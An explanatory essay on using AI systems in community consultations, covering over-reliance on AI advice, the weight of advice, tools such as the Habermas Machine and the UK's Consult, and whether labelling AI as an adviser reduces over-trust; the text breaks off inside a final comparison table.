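# AI systems as contributors to community decisions, and labels that show the AI share of a text

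## AI systems in community decisions and the problem of over-trust

Councils, residents' associations and online communities now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they consult people and make decisions together. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that read and write text. They sort comments, draft proposals and answer questions, and people then vote or decide. This saves a good deal of labour, but people may accept a system's output when they should reject it, which is an old problem in working with machines.

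Suppose a council asks the residents of one street how to rebuild it and receives 400 comments. An AI system groups the comments under headings (parking, cycling, deliveries, noise), summarises them in two pages and drafts a proposal for a one-way street with a cycle lane. At the meeting, the residents discuss the draft, change a line about loading bays and vote it through. Hardly anyone has read the 400 comments. Nine comments came from wheelchair users who asked for a dropped kerb outside the clinic, but the summary left this request out. The residents were entitled to put it back, but could only do so if they noticed it was missing.

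The scene is invented, though its parts are ordinary by now. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* examines 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. Sorting comments, answering residents' questions and translating are the most widespread, according to the announcement that appeared as Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). Four jobs matter most for the street plan:

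- **Summarising.** The UK Department for Transport used a tool that sorts consultation responses into themes on its national transport strategy, as Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports.
- **Drafting.** West Tamar Council in Tasmania produced a 10-year strategic plan with AI help, at about a fifth of the usual price by its chief executive's account, and some residents complained that the result lacked local relevance (Head Topics' *Tasmanian Council Uses AI to Produce 10-Year Strategic Plan* carries the story).
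- **Advising.** CivicChats, a chatbot that the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes, explains ballot measures to voters and has a mode that argues against the user's own position.
- **Moderating.** The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform nudges participants who have gone quiet and helps to keep talk on the agenda, according to People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1*.

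The people who run such systems usually respond to worries about error by citing human checks. Staff at the Department for Transport review the themes before the tool applies them. The platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) requires a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussion. These rules are sensible because there are errors to catch. In a UK government study of another consultation tool, Consult, the model found all the themes in only three-fifths of responses, although People Powered adds that human reviewers also disagree with one another on this task. Overney (2025), in *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication*, warns that AI systems often understand local conditions poorly. This weakness matters more for decisions about a street than for a national strategy. A rule requiring human review does not determine how closely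 people check the output, which depends on their behaviour.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires a person to tell right advice from wrong.

Suppose a user receives AI advice on 100 yes-or-no questions. The advice is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20, and she does not know which.

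| | Advice is right (80) | Advice is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 76 (appropriate) | 12 (over-reliance) |
| She rejects | 4 (under-reliance) | 8 (appropriate) |

Her rate of under-reliance is 4 out of the 80 cases the AI system got right, or 5%. Her rate of over-reliance is 12 out of the 20 it got wrong, or 60%. She makes 84 correct decisions in 100, four more than the system would have made alone, so the partnership works on average. But that total does not show that she catches fewer than half of the system's errors, and if the errors fall mostly on one group of residents, a good average does not help them.

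The 60% figure also has a weakness, because she might have made some of those 12 mistakes without any advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half measured over-reliance in this simple way, which cannot distinguish a person misled by the AI from one who happened to make the same error. Researchers can fix this by having participants answer before they see the advice. If our user did so, and had already picked the same wrong answer on 7 of the 12, then she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 5 times. In all, she started with the right answer and received wrong advice 13 times, and she kept her answer in 8 of those cases, or 62%. Researchers call this share relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer when she starts out wrong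 and the AI is right.

Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded a first answer in this way, but public consultations seldom do. Residents who find a finished draft in the meeting papers have no earlier view on record, so nobody can tell afterwards how far the draft moved them. Twenty of the 22 experiments also relied on lay people or crowd workers, who often had little at stake in the tasks, which limits how far the rates apply to neighbours arguing about their own street.

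Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is a choice about effort rather than a flaw of the mind. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and they made the AI's suggestion easier to check, but they made no difference on easy mazes. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. This account fits the street meeting, where a resident must read 400 comments to check the summary and gains only a slightly better-informed vote among many.

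The same paper cites an earlier experiment that made people think before relying on the AI, for instance by making them wait for its explanation. Over-reliance fell, but so did acceptance of correct advice, and overall the participants did no better than people who had worked without the AI. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious can therefore lead them to reject correct advice instead of accepting wrong advice, so anyone testing a remedy has to report the rates of both errors.

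### The weight of advice

Many questions in a consultation have no yes or no. They concern amounts: how much traffic, how much money, how many parking spaces. For these, psychologists use the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, then sees the estimate of an adviser, who may be a person or a machine, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the judge has moved:

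weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A resident guesses that 40 cars an hour use the street. The AI system estimates 60, and she changes her guess to 55. The weight she gave the advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she accepted it completely.

A weight of 0.75 does not by itself show that she trusted the advice too much. If the true count is 58, the advice has cut her error from 18 cars to 3, but if it is 42, the advice has raised her error from 2 to 13. Over many estimates, a high weight is a mistake only when the adviser is not accurate enough, relative to the judge, to justify it. If their errors are independent and neither consistently estimates too high or too low, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is V(judge) / (V(judge) + V(adviser)),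 where V is the variance of each one's errors. The best weight is therefore 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.75 when the adviser's errors have a third of the variance of the judge's.

By this standard people tend to take too little advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight of advice; age, gender and culture made no difference. This matters for any plan to change how people treat an AI system by changing what they hear about it, but a flattering description raises the weight of bad advice as readily as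 that of good advice.

An average weight of 0.3 might come from people who always move three-tenths of the way towards the advice, or from people who ignore it seven times in ten and adopt it fully the other three. Only the second group ever hands the decision over completely. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people judge the mix of colours in a display over many rounds with a machine adviser, so they could look at each person separately. Most participants blended their own estimate with the machine's. The weight also depends on how researchers calculate it, so a claim that people "give AI a weight of one half" is of little use without the method. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, the weight on a personal AI was 0.55 when the researchers fitted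 one weight to the pooled data. It was 0.41 when they used the formula above, left out cases where the advice and first estimate nearly coincided, and capped the ratios between 0 and 1. By the formula, a human expert scored 0.44, close to the AI's score.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and reported trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It leads to over-reliance, and it may come from a belief that the machine knows better or from reduced attention. In the second experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the rate at which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points. The share of correct answers fell by about 18 points, while confidence rose steeply. Higher stakes reduced the extra confidence but did not detectably improve accuracy.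 This result is hard to square with the maze experiments, where money helped. A possible reason is that the whole maze is visible on the screen, so a motivated person can trace the route and find the mistake, whereas many questions offer no such check.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people prefer their own or another person's judgement to an algorithm's, and so may reject good advice. Love and colleagues recount the experiment that made the idea famous, in which Dietvorst and colleagues had participants make forecasts alongside an algorithm. Those who saw the algorithm err lost more trust in it than others lost in a human who made the same mistake. Later results are mixed. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) notes that some experiments find aversion, some find a preference for algorithms and some find neither. *The Social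 Intelligence Reliance Halo* concludes from a wider survey that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable. It varies with the task, with people's expertise and with whether they have watched the system fail. It therefore seems wrong to sort a town into believers and sceptics, since the same resident may accept the summary of comments without question and refuse to believe the traffic forecast.

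A council also cannot find out who over-relies on an AI system by asking people how much they trust it. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is what the person then does. Someone may distrust a tool but use it anyway for lack of time, or like it and ignore it. Love and colleagues cite several experiments in which trust did not match reliance, a pattern known from one of them as the "trust reliance paradox". In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advice as far more convincing than human advice (5.01 against 3.45 on average) and as more reliable, yet neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake. A questionnaire would have overstated the AI's influence in that case. At the street meeting, a questionnaire could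 as easily understate it, since residents might tell a pollster that they distrust AI and still pass the draft almost unchanged.

### Two proposals

Two design ideas address this problem. The first treats the AI system as a contributor that may propose text, options or advice but cannot decide the outcome. Residents would receive the street plan as one participant's suggestion, which they could amend or reject, and the hope is that people examine a suggestion more closely than a finished answer. Experiments on AI roles are relevant to this, as is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, where AI systems write notes and people decide which ones appear. But *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports that people become less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they have even slight control over it, so reminding residents that they decide could make them readier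 to accept the plan.

The other idea is to disclose the AI share, the portion of a text or decision that comes from an AI system, counted by a stated method. Before they vote, residents might read at the top of the plan that the system wrote 70% of its wording.

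## What separates a contributor from an authority

An authority, unlike a contributor, can settle the matter, either because the rules give it that power or because everyone else defers to it. Under the rules of the street consultation, the AI system is a contributor, since only residents vote. It could still become an authority if the residents all defer to its draft.

Three powers separate an authority from a contributor. The first is the right to decide, which the rules assign. The second is what political scientists call agenda control, the power to choose what goes to the vote and how it is worded. The third is the power to have one's account accepted without checking. Town halls divided these powers among people long before AI. Councillors vote, the clerk words the motions, and the others accept the engineer's traffic count without checking it.

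An AI system can lack the right to decide and still hold the other two powers. In the street consultation, it wrote the only plan under discussion, and the residents accepted its two-page summary as a fair account of 400 comments. Calling such a system a "contributor" is correct under the rules but misrepresents its influence. This can happen even if the system has no aims of its own, because a default setting or one line in an official's instructions can shape the plan without anyone at the meeting knowing.

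One can judge how much power a system has in practice by who can refuse, amend or replace its text, how much effort or risk that involves, and whether anyone sees what the text leaves out.

### An AI mediator: the Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that a divided group can endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through communication. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports their experiments, in which 5,734 participants worked in small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

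Each participant first writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many candidate statements, 32 for instance, and a second model predicts from each opinion how its writer would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, and the group sees only the leading statements. The participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner in writing. The system drafts new statements in response to these criticisms, the participants rank them, and they finally choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same team, reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular.

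Participants preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The summary of *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions with each other. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample.

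A participant can easily refuse a statement by ranking it last. Amending it is harder, because she can write a criticism but the system does the rewriting, and she cannot put her own statement on the ballot. Participants also don't see most of the selection. If the system drafts 32 candidates and shows four, it has discarded 28 based on predicted votes. A bad prediction could remove the statement she would have ranked first without her ever knowing.

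The way the system combines votes also matters. Suppose five people would score statement A at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and statement B at 6 each. If the rule adds up the scores, A wins by 37 to 30. If the rule counts only the lowest score, B wins by 6 to 1. The team tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the machine. Tessler and colleagues consider it an advantage that designers can set this rule openly, even to amplify minorities. The finished machine, which combines rankings, weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size in the first round, but gave minorities more than their proportional weight after the criticisms. The participants did not choose this extra weight, though it may well be desirable.

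*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises objections to these hidden choices. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the method of adding up votes all carry a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe objects to the target itself. On his reading, Habermas never asked people to steer their discussions towards consensus, so a machine that searches for the most agreeable statement may get in the way of people working out their own position. Both critics object to the machine's control over the options. The 56% preference does not answer them, because people can like a statement without having had much say in what they were choosing from.

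The machine has one advantage over the street consultation, which is that each participant can see at once whether the statement includes her opinion. In a small group, these checks together catch most of what could be left out, but not what nobody in the group knew. According to the system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

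### AI summaries of thousands of comments

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county asked residents what they wanted from the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them using Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. After the voting closed, Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, grouped the ideas by theme, measured the agreement on each and produced a public report within minutes.

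The AI's power was limited because residents voted on each other's words before it had written any, so it did not control their options. Its influence began with the planners, who could now read a report instead of 3,940 ideas. The votes remain as a separate record, so anyone with the data can check a claim that an idea was popular. Finding an idea that the report omits takes longer, because somebody has to read the originals. Officials also kept the job of writing the plan, and Government Technology quotes one of them on the "hard work ahead" of incorporating the feedback.

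Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* lists among its main results 28 days of saved work and a survey in which 83% of residents expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. The survey shows that people had confidence in the report, but judging whether that confidence was justified would require comparing the report with the original comments.

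The UK government has compared its consultation tool, Consult, with human reviewers. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question, officials revise the list, and the tool then assigns themes to every response. Its first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*). Six reviewers checked the themes the tool had assigned and corrected them with tickboxes. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), written by the team that built the tool, reports an F1 score of 0.76.

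F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found, and precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a resident complains about parking and noise and the tool files the comment only under parking, recall is 0.5, precision is 1, and F1 is 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67.

The average does not show an important weakness: the tool often missed reasons outside its list of themes. Reviewers marked 793 responses as "Other", meaning that the response gave a reason not on the list, while the tool used that label only 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the tool's label "No Reason Given", because they judged that the person had given a reason. Reviewers added some of the "Other" labels by mistake or used them for general disapproval,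 so the true number of missed reasons is lower than 793.

Human editing can lose themes too. When the reviewers went back over these responses, they found that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced at the start, before the tool condensed it and officials reworked the result. They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's original themes more and changed them less.

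Correcting one of Consult's thousands of labels also took much less effort than correcting its list of themes, which determined what the tool could find. Checking the labels on one response took a median of 23 seconds. Changing the list took several rounds of discussion and an engineer to make the changes, and officials worried about getting it wrong because they could not edit it after signing it off.

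Later tests produced higher scores. For a consultation on disability benefits, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged on 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical labels only 65% of the time. The builders infer that the tool is at least as good as a human process. But every reviewer started from the tool's labels, so the tool could score higher even if its labels were no better than theirs. If two reviewers independently changed the labels on 27% of responses and never made the same change, each would agree with the tool 73% of the time, but they would agree with each other only where both left the labels alone, or 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73).

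The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests of the department's own tool. F1 was 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing the AI's work, and 0.93 when they edited the AI's labels. The department names anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, as the likely danger. The two tests used different data, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap, but 0.75 is the safer guide to how the tool performs unaided.

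Human checking may also decrease as officials come to rely on the tool. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. If 22 hours is the total, and each check took about as long as in the other two consultations, the experts had time to check around 4,000 responses. They also read major stakeholders' submissions in full, which is a reasonable use of their time but makes a human more likely to read an organisation's response than an individual's.

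### An AI system that writes the only proposal

In the simplest arrangement, the street plan, the council asks a language model for one draft and puts it to a vote. Residents can reject the draft and keep the street as it is, or amend it from the floor, as they did with the loading bays, but to replace it, somebody has to write another plan.

A small model shows how much power this gives the drafter. The street has 60 parking spaces, and the vote is about how many to keep. Each resident has a preferred number and votes for the plan if it is closer to that number than 60 is. The middle resident prefers 30, while half of her neighbours want fewer and half want more. A plan for 30 spaces passes. Plans for 55 and for 5 would also pass, because she and everyone who wants fewer spaces than she does would prefer either one to 60. Any number from 1 to 59 wins a majority against 60.

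If any resident can propose a rival number and the meeting votes on the proposals in pairs, a draft of 55 loses once someone proposes 30, because 30 beats every other number. Residents have the same votes as before, but the outcome moves to the middle because they can add an option.

In practice, preparing a rival plan for a whole street takes measurements, cost estimates and several evenings of work, while the AI draft took minutes. Few people will do that much work because a plan is slightly wrong. Residents could reduce the imbalance by using AI to write rival drafts, provided they had access to the comments and traffic data that the council's system used.

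Even if amendments are easy to make, the dropped kerb may not be restored, because the wheelchair users who asked for it may not be at the meeting.

### Conditions for a real contributor role

An AI system is a contributor in practice, as well as under the rules, only if people can reject its output without ending up much worse off. That depends on what happens after a refusal. In the parking model, if the street has 60 spaces now, the drafter can get any plan for 1 to 59 spaces passed. If the street had 35 spaces, only plans for 26 to 34 would win, because the middle resident already has nearly what she wants. The worse the fallback, the more a majority will accept. A council that says "this plan or we lose the grant" has given its drafter a great deal of power, and it could take back most of that power by allowing time for a second draft.

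People must also be able to submit alternatives to the AI's text and have them judged by the same rules, as human writers can on Community Notes. The Habermas Machine would come closer to this if participants could add their own statements to the ranking. Permission to submit an alternative is a weak safeguard if the AI's draft arrives the night before the meeting, because people have little time to write one.

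Errors must be traceable. A reader must be able to go from a sentence in the summary to the comments behind it, and to find the comments that the summary left out. The Department for Transport does part of this. Its tool gives a written reason for each theme and separately lists points that only a few people raised but that could matter for policy. Officials also read a random sample of responses to check whether the tool has missed a main theme. Sampling works less well for small groups. If officials read 40 of the 400 street comments at random, the chance that they see none of the nine about the kerb is about 38%. If they read 100, the chance falls to about 7%, but the reading takes one to five hours, based on the department's experience.

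The people who wrote the comments can do some of this checking more easily. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes how the planning service for Greater Cambridge summarises each comment as a person submits it and lets that person amend the summary first. A wheelchair user would see immediately if the summary left out her request. She could not see whether the request was lost later, when the system merged her comment with hundreds of others, so a council would need to show her that step as well.

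Finally, a person must answer for the result. The Department for Transport states that the human decision-maker remains accountable for any policy that follows a consultation. But a resident whose comment the system misread also needs someone who will correct the error. DSIT's *Consult* (May 2025), the official record for the tool of that name, states under appeals: "No decisions are made by the tool, so no appeals process exists." It refers members of the public to each department's usual procedures. The tool does not make decisions, but an inaccurate summary can still do harm if officials believe it and leave a request out of the options. Whoever signs for the summary therefore needs enough time and access to find such errors.

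### The objection that people keep the final vote

A defender of these systems can reply that people keep the final vote, and that only the vote should matter. Officials have long drafted plans for others to approve. People also forget things. DSIT describes an early test of Consult in which human labellers made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases, while the tool made none. And a drafter who knows that a bad plan will be voted down has a reason to write a better one.

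All of this is true, and it is a good argument against holding AI drafts to a standard that no clerk ever met. The vote protects residents from any plan that a majority likes less than the present street. But in the parking example that still leaves 59 possible plans, and the vote does not determine which of them is put to residents. Overney cites Arnstein's argument, which was aimed at human officials, that participation without a redistribution of power is frustrating for people who have none. An AI system makes this problem worse in one respect. When a clerk had to read all 400 comments to write the summary, at least one person at the meeting could say whether anyone had asked about the kerb. If an AI system has read the comments instead, there may be nobody at the meeting who can answer.

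How much residents need to control the options, rather than just vote on them, depends on the decision. A vote is enough for choosing between two bench colours, because residents can see both and know what they are turning down. A street plan that condenses 400 comments doesn't show them what they are turning down, and neither does a vote on the plan at the end.

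## Whether an advisory role reduces over-trust

A council that wants residents to examine an AI draft more closely could print a line at the top: "This is advice from an AI system. Residents decide." The case for such advisory framing rests on four premises:

1. People defer to an AI system partly because of the standing they ascribe to it, meaning how competent and authoritative they take it to be.
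2. Presenting the system as an adviser lowers that standing.
3. People check advice more closely when they think less of its source.
4. Checking removes more bad advice than good.

The argument needs all four claims to hold. Experiments support the claim that standing matters, although the effect is small. They give little support to the claim that a new title changes standing. Whether checking helps depends heavily on how often the AI is right.

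### A new name or a new task

An "advisory role" can mean a change in how an AI system's output is labelled or in what the system is asked to produce. If only the label changes, the same street plan might be called "the AI's plan", "an adviser's suggestion" or "an idea from a neighbour". If the task changes, the system might set out the evidence for and against a one-way street, or raise objections to whatever plan the residents favour, and leave the conclusion to them.

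A council can quickly change how it describes an AI system's role. Changing the system's task is more demanding, because residents receive different information and have to do more of the thinking themselves. If they then decide differently, the information may be the cause, regardless of what the system is called. We can therefore learn little about the effect of changing the task from experiments on wording, and vice versa.

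### Identical advice under a human or an AI name

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested whether the source's name matters by keeping the advice the same and changing only who supposedly gave it. The study used four tasks with crowd workers: dating paintings, recognising cities in photographs, spotting sarcasm in online posts and guessing people's incomes from census data. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and answered again. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts added. One group saw it beside an icon of a person and the other beside an icon of a computer, and the researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate.

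| Task | Answers changed after "human" advice | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Who participants thought was better at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Incomes | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |

Naming the source of advice as a human or an AI changed how often participants used it by about six percentage points, in favour of whichever source they believed was better at the task. When participants did use the advice, they moved about as far towards a human's answer as towards an AI's.

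Belief in the source mattered less than people's confidence in their own first answer. In the researchers' statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief raised the odds of changing an answer by about 28%, while the same increase in confidence cut the odds by about 44%. The effect of belief was also unstable. When the researchers repeated the paintings task and described the same advice as 65% or 95% accurate, the effect disappeared in one case and reversed in the other.

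Participants who gave the advice on paintings more weight did better, because it was right more often than they were (77% against 66%). Accuracy rose by 11.8 points when the advice carried the AI name and by 7.1 points when it carried the human name. A label that lowered the AI's standing would have made these participants less accurate.

Experts may react less to whether advice is labeled as AI or human. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a skin lesion, this time with advice from a real AI model. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers when the advice was labeled as AI and 29.8% when it was labeled as human. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice at all. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The "human" adviser was also an anonymous stranger, whereas a doctor would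 normally ask a colleague she knows.

In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time, and the better description raised this by less than two percentage points. Such descriptions had a larger effect in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, though it measured weight of advice (how far people move toward the advice) rather than how often they switched answers.

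The effect of the description also varied with people's general trust in AI. People with above-average trust were substantially more likely to follow the algorithm if they read that it had passed its tests, while the description made less difference to people with little trust. If a modest description works the same way, it will mostly affect people who already like AI. They may be the ones who need it, but a council should not expect it to reassure sceptics.

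*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. This suggests that the label "algorithm" did not itself make people more deferential, but they may still have followed both sources too readily.

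These studies are from an earlier period, when the advice people received was a category or a score rather than a fluent two-page draft. They support a weak form of the first premise. Beliefs about the source do affect whether people listen, but only by a few percentage points, and advice labeled "AI" does not always carry more authority than advice labeled "expert" or "other people".

### Whether a title lowers the standing of a language model

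In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of framing language models in different ways. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, that shared an introduction, narrator and style. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described the jobs they suit, and one presented them as companions. A control group watched no video. In the second of two experiments, 604 participants then answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta.

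People who watched the companion video gave language models higher ratings for mental capacities such as remembering things or having intentions. The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings. Reliance hardly changed. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. These differences are well within the margin of error, but that margin is wide enough to hide an effect of a few points.

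None of the videos called the model an adviser. The tool video comes closest because it presents the model as serving goals people set. It had no detectable effect on overall reliance, and a five-minute video is a much stronger intervention than one line at the top of a street plan. "Adviser" might work better than "tool", but it could just as well work worse. Legal and financial advisers have qualifications and charge for their time, so a resident who had seen the system as a text generator may think more highly of it after reading that it "advises" the council.

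All participants in the experiment made the final decision themselves, as the residents do, yet they gave the same answer as Theta on about 80% of the questions it got wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that some participants may already have held the wrong belief, so this figure may overstate Theta's influence. Even so, having the final decision did not lead people to reject most of Theta's wrong answers.

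The style of a text also affects how much readers trust it, and a label may not change that. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compares advice written in different styles, under correct labels, false labels and no label. Participants rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on trust and on their intention to rely on it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and neither true nor false labels detectably changed this gap. Ratings can differ sharply from what people do, but these results suggest that if a ten-page text is labeled "advice" and reads like an engineer's report, residents may respond to its style more than to its label.

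Using a system can also change how people rate it. Among people who had watched the tool video, those who then answered eight questions with Theta's help rated the thinking abilities of language models at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for those who had only watched. The average rating also fell between Chen and colleagues' first experiment, in November 2024, and their second, in August 2025, perhaps because people had become more familiar with the technology. A council might give residents a more realistic view of its system by letting them try it on a few comments they know well than by finding the right word to describe it.

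### Checking more or listening less

If a label did lower the AI's standing, residents could read the draft more carefully or ignore it more often. Either would reduce over-reliance, but only careful reading would help them tell good advice from bad.

The results of the older experiments look more like people ignoring advice than examining it carefully. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' results, the name of the source changed how often people used the advice, but there is no sign that people who thought less of the source examined its advice more closely. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched their answers without separating good switches from bad ones, so the small effect they found could reflect either more careful judgment or plain distrust.

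In the study by Chen and colleagues, half of Theta's answers contained a contradiction. All groups followed these answers less often than the consistent ones, but the difference was largest among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants. The video seems to have made them more alert to a visible flaw. But it also explained how a language model produces text, and that explanation may have had more effect than the word "machine".

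Even this alertness had limited value in the experiment, because the researchers had made half of Theta's inconsistent answers right and half of its consistent answers wrong. Anyone who used contradiction as the only warning sign would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better clue, but many errors come without one. For example, a summary of 400 comments can be consistent and still leave out the dropped kerb.

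People also check advice selectively. In the second experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, citizens followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that relied on nationality to predict risk. The researchers think the scandal had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the earlier participants in other ways. If awareness was the cause, a specific warning ("this summary may miss requests from small groups") might reduce over-trust more than a general reminder that the AI only advises.

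### What checking costs

Suppose the label works and people do become more critical. Whether they make better decisions depends on how often the AI is right.

The user in the earlier example makes 16 mistakes on 100 questions, with an AI that is right on 80 of them. After reading that the AI is only an adviser, she becomes more critical. Her over-reliance falls from 60% to 40% of the AI's 20 wrong answers, which prevents 4 mistakes, but her under-reliance rises from 5% to 10% of its 80 right answers, which adds 4. She still makes 16 mistakes, even though her over-reliance fell by 20 points and her under-reliance rose by only 5.

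In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, over-reliance falls by *a* percentage points and under-reliance rises by *b*, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

An advisory role helps only if *a*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *a* is the fall in over-reliance, *b* is the rise in under-reliance, and *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right. If the AI is right 65% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than about 1.9 points for each point that under-reliance rises. At 80% it has to fall by more than 4 points, and at 90% by more than 9.

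Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, but they seldom do equal harm. If following a wrong recommendation would harm someone badly and rejecting a right one would only mean an evening's work, a council may reasonably accept lower accuracy in exchange for less over-reliance.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested a change of task at two levels of AI accuracy. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people managed about 80% of the time without help. Participants gave a first answer, received help from the AI and then gave a final answer. The AI had one of three roles:

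- The **recommender** named the category it considered most likely and highlighted words for and against it.
- The **analyser** highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them.
- The **devil's advocate** highlighted only words that counted against the participant's own answer and pointed to one alternative. It did this even when the AI's own prediction agreed with the participant.

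The AI was right on 18 of the 20 items (90%) for half of the groups and on 13 (65%) for the other half. The researchers told participants which accuracy to expect. The table shows the main differences between the roles.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Higher with the recommender than with either other role | Higher with the analyser than with the devil's advocate |
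| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Lower with the analyser and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lower with the recommender than with either other role | Higher with the devil's advocate |

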